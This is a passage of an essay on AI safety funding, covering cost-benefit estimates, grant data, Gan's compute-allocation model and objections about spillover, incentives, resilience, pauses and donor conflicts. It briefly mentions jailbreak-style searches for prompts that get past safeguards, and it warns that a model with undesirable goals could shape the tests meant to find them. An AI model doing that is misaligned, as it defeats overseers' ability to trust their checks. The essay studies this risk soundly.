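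| Yearly risk without spending | Halving it costs 10% of GDP a year | Halving it costs 1% of GDP a year | Halving it costs 0.1% of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 6.3% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2.9% | 0.63% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.29% |

A yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about 1 percent over a decade, as in Jones's baseline. Jones's assumption about effectiveness corresponds to the left-hand column, since 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years equals one year's GDP.

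The high estimate of current spending on long-term risk, $4.5 billion, is about 0.014 percent of American GDP. Every entry in the table is either zero or at least twenty times that share. Current spending would be about right only if safety work were extraordinarily cheap. For example, if $325 million a year were enough to halve the risk, the best amount to spend would be between $3 billion and $4 billion a year for the two lower risks in the table.

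Both calculations leave out benefits to people in other countries, so they understate the case for American spending. They also assume that people value avoiding a large shared risk in the same way as a small private one, and nobody can observe whether they do. The biggest uncertainty is how much a billion dollars of safety work reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers have no measurements of this, so Jones tried values ranging from no effect to removing nearly all of the removable risk.

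### What the next dollar would buy

A field can be badly underfunded and still be unable to use much more money well this year. Its absorptive capacity is how much more money it can use well in a given period with the people, organizations and ideas it has. The best evidence of that capacity comes from the proposals that funders receive.

Small projects still go unfunded. In one 2026 round described by Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but only 33 received grants, which averaged about $30,000, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding those projects at the same average size would have cost less than $2 million. This is evidence of a funding gap, but it doesn't show that such projects could use hundreds of millions of dollars.

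The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 suggests a larger unmet need. Its organizers had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in grants, but they recommended $63 million. But the chief executive of the company that organizes the round said that its process had delayed decisions and prevented some recommended grants from going ahead.

An increase in total funding does not necessarily reach small applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. In 2025, when total funding was rising quickly, it gave only $1.2 million. It has since closed, and a successor has taken over its work. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has made up part of the shortfall with more than 1,200 grants totaling $9 million, nearly all of them in 2026.

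Funding can increase the amount of money the field is able to use, though slowly. BlueDot pays people up to $200,000 while they move into safety work, and Coefficient Giving is offering founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start and expand organizations. These grants may do little to reduce risk in their first year, but they determine how much the field can use later. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, donors offer far more than the field can use in 2028, but by 2035 the field could use $14.9 billion a year, more than twice what donors would be offering.

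Compute is a different kind of constraint because laboratories already have it and can move it between uses within days. Gan models a laboratory that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. In this scenario, danger builds up every month that a dangerous AI exists, and each increase in capability adds more, however slowly it happens. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger from then on, so research done earlier covers more months and more capability increases.

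In Gan's main scenario, the laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received over the period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures rest on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is, so they are not evidence that it works. But they show that if it works at all, waiting for the field to mature could mean missing the period when the research is most valuable.

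Gan also asks whether the computing for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. Slowing capability research gives safety research more time, but it delays better models and keeps customers waiting for the computing that will become free when the research ends. If that computing could serve customers immediately, taking computing from customers causes the smaller loss in the main scenario. Taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss when research uses more than 64 percent of a laboratory's computing, because a cut then causes less delay. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of compute spending going to purposes other than serving paying customers, so capability research would be the better source there.

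AI could ease the shortage of people if it can do safety research itself, because a funder could then get more research by buying more computing. AI has improved fastest at tasks where success is easy to check. Some safety work is like this, such as searching for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Deciding which dangers matter, or whether an experiment's results would apply to a future system, is much more open-ended. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that leading AI agents had produced in a test of open-ended AI research. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

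That result is a reason not to hold all the money back until AI can do the work, but it could soon be out of date. Safety researchers would also need a way to check what the AI produced. Bengio and colleagues' concern about false but convincing answers is especially serious here, because a model with undesirable goals could be helping to write the tests meant to find those goals. Funding for checking AI-written research therefore becomes more valuable as AI improves, even if human researchers can do less of the research.

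### Safety research may speed up AI development

Some safety techniques make models more useful, which can bring more dangerous models sooner. Gan treats this as an important uncertainty. A regulator would lose little by committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how safety research works, but only if the research did not also advance capabilities.

This objection applies to training methods that make a model more obedient, but much less to tests for dangerous abilities or studies of whether a company's safeguards work. Funders can favor such tests and studies, though they would still sometimes choose badly, since researchers often can't tell in advance how others will use a result. The objection is a good reason to choose projects carefully but only weakly supports spending less overall.

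### Companies might pay for safety anyway

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent failures that customers notice, and they probably spend more on safety than charities do. If donors also paid to prevent those failures, companies could spend less on preventing them, and the total would hardly change.

Companies would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. Anthropic's shareholders could lose at most the value of the company, which was $1.5 trillion at its share offering, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about $15 billion. At $10 million per life, a 1 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of about $34 trillion, more than two thousand times as much. Company leaders also value their own lives and other people's, but a competitor may take the risk if they don't. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition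 can push companies to cut corners.

Jones draws the same conclusion about incentives and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. American AI investment is about $581 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes to computing equipment, a 1 percent tax would raise almost $4 billion a year, nearly as much as the high estimate of all current spending on risk. The money would be less likely to displace companies' own efforts if it went to work they have little reason to do, such as independent testing and research whose results might delay a product.

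### Present harms and resilience may deserve the money more

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses against AI's dangers, not only safe models. They expect that highly capable models will remain widely available, so somebody will eventually misuse one, however carefully the leading companies train theirs. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that resilience can reduce AI's risks without sweeping restrictions on technology, but that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

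The claim that resilience is the most neglected area is hard to verify because nobody counts resilience spending consistently. Ordinary spending on computer security and public health also protects people from AI-assisted attacks. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is about 190 times the resilience grants the foundation was preparing in June, so the commitment is a poor measure of what resilience work receives now.

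The two kinds of spending also overlap. Bengio and colleagues reject a choice between present and future harms, and their one-third target includes defenses against misuse. Better ways to see what a model is doing could reveal both discrimination in lending decisions and an attempt to deceive its developers. But some resilience work, such as securing hospitals and producing vaccines quickly, would save lives after an AI-assisted attack but offer much less protection against a system able to get around every defense people build. The budget for each should depend on how likely someone thinks such a system is, and people who doubt the danger have good reason to favor resilience.

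### Only limits on development might help

Some critics of the AI industry think research cannot make highly capable AI safe in time, and that only slowing or stopping its development would reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and they say governments would need to take extreme measures if the work proved too difficult.

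This argument is more about what to fund than how much to spend. Long-term risk funding already pays for people who want limits on AI development. Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits for AI development, certification of data centers and off-switches. He has also offered at least $5 million toward a prize for inspections between AI laboratories. These projects cost far less than training large models, so a funder who supported only limits might want a smaller budget than one who also supported laboratory research.

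Gan's distinction between two kinds of risk helps explain what limits could achieve by themselves. Slower development gives researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it doesn't remove the danger of reaching that level, and it prolongs exposure to existing models. A pause would therefore be much more useful if researchers used it to learn how to make the next model safe. A permanent ban would keep developers from ever reaching the dangerous level, but governments would have to enforce it indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to making it the main defense.

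### Donors may profit from the companies they are meant to restrain

Most of the new money donors hope to give comes from the companies whose products create the risk. In PierreChuzeville's middle scenario, if the founders owned one more percentage point of Anthropic, that would add $326 million a year, more than the scenario's estimate of the whole field's funding in 2025. Researchers who depend on these donors have a reason not to recommend measures that would lower the value of the donors' shares.

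Refusing all such money would leave the field much smaller. Its effect on research depends partly on who chooses the projects. Coefficient Giving gives away its shares in AI companies, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outside evaluators to recommend grants, although its donors still decide whether to fund them. These arrangements reduce the conflict of interest but can't remove it, because a donor who dislikes the results can give less the following year.

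Public money would help with this problem, but the genome program shows that it brings others. The researchers who studied the program's science had a legal right to 5 percent of its budget, yet they still depended on the officials in charge of that science. A chip tax or a fixed share for AI would have the same problem if an agency that promotes AI, or the companies, controlled the spending. Researchers would be better protected if a separate body awarded the grants and the law fixed that body's income for several years at a time.
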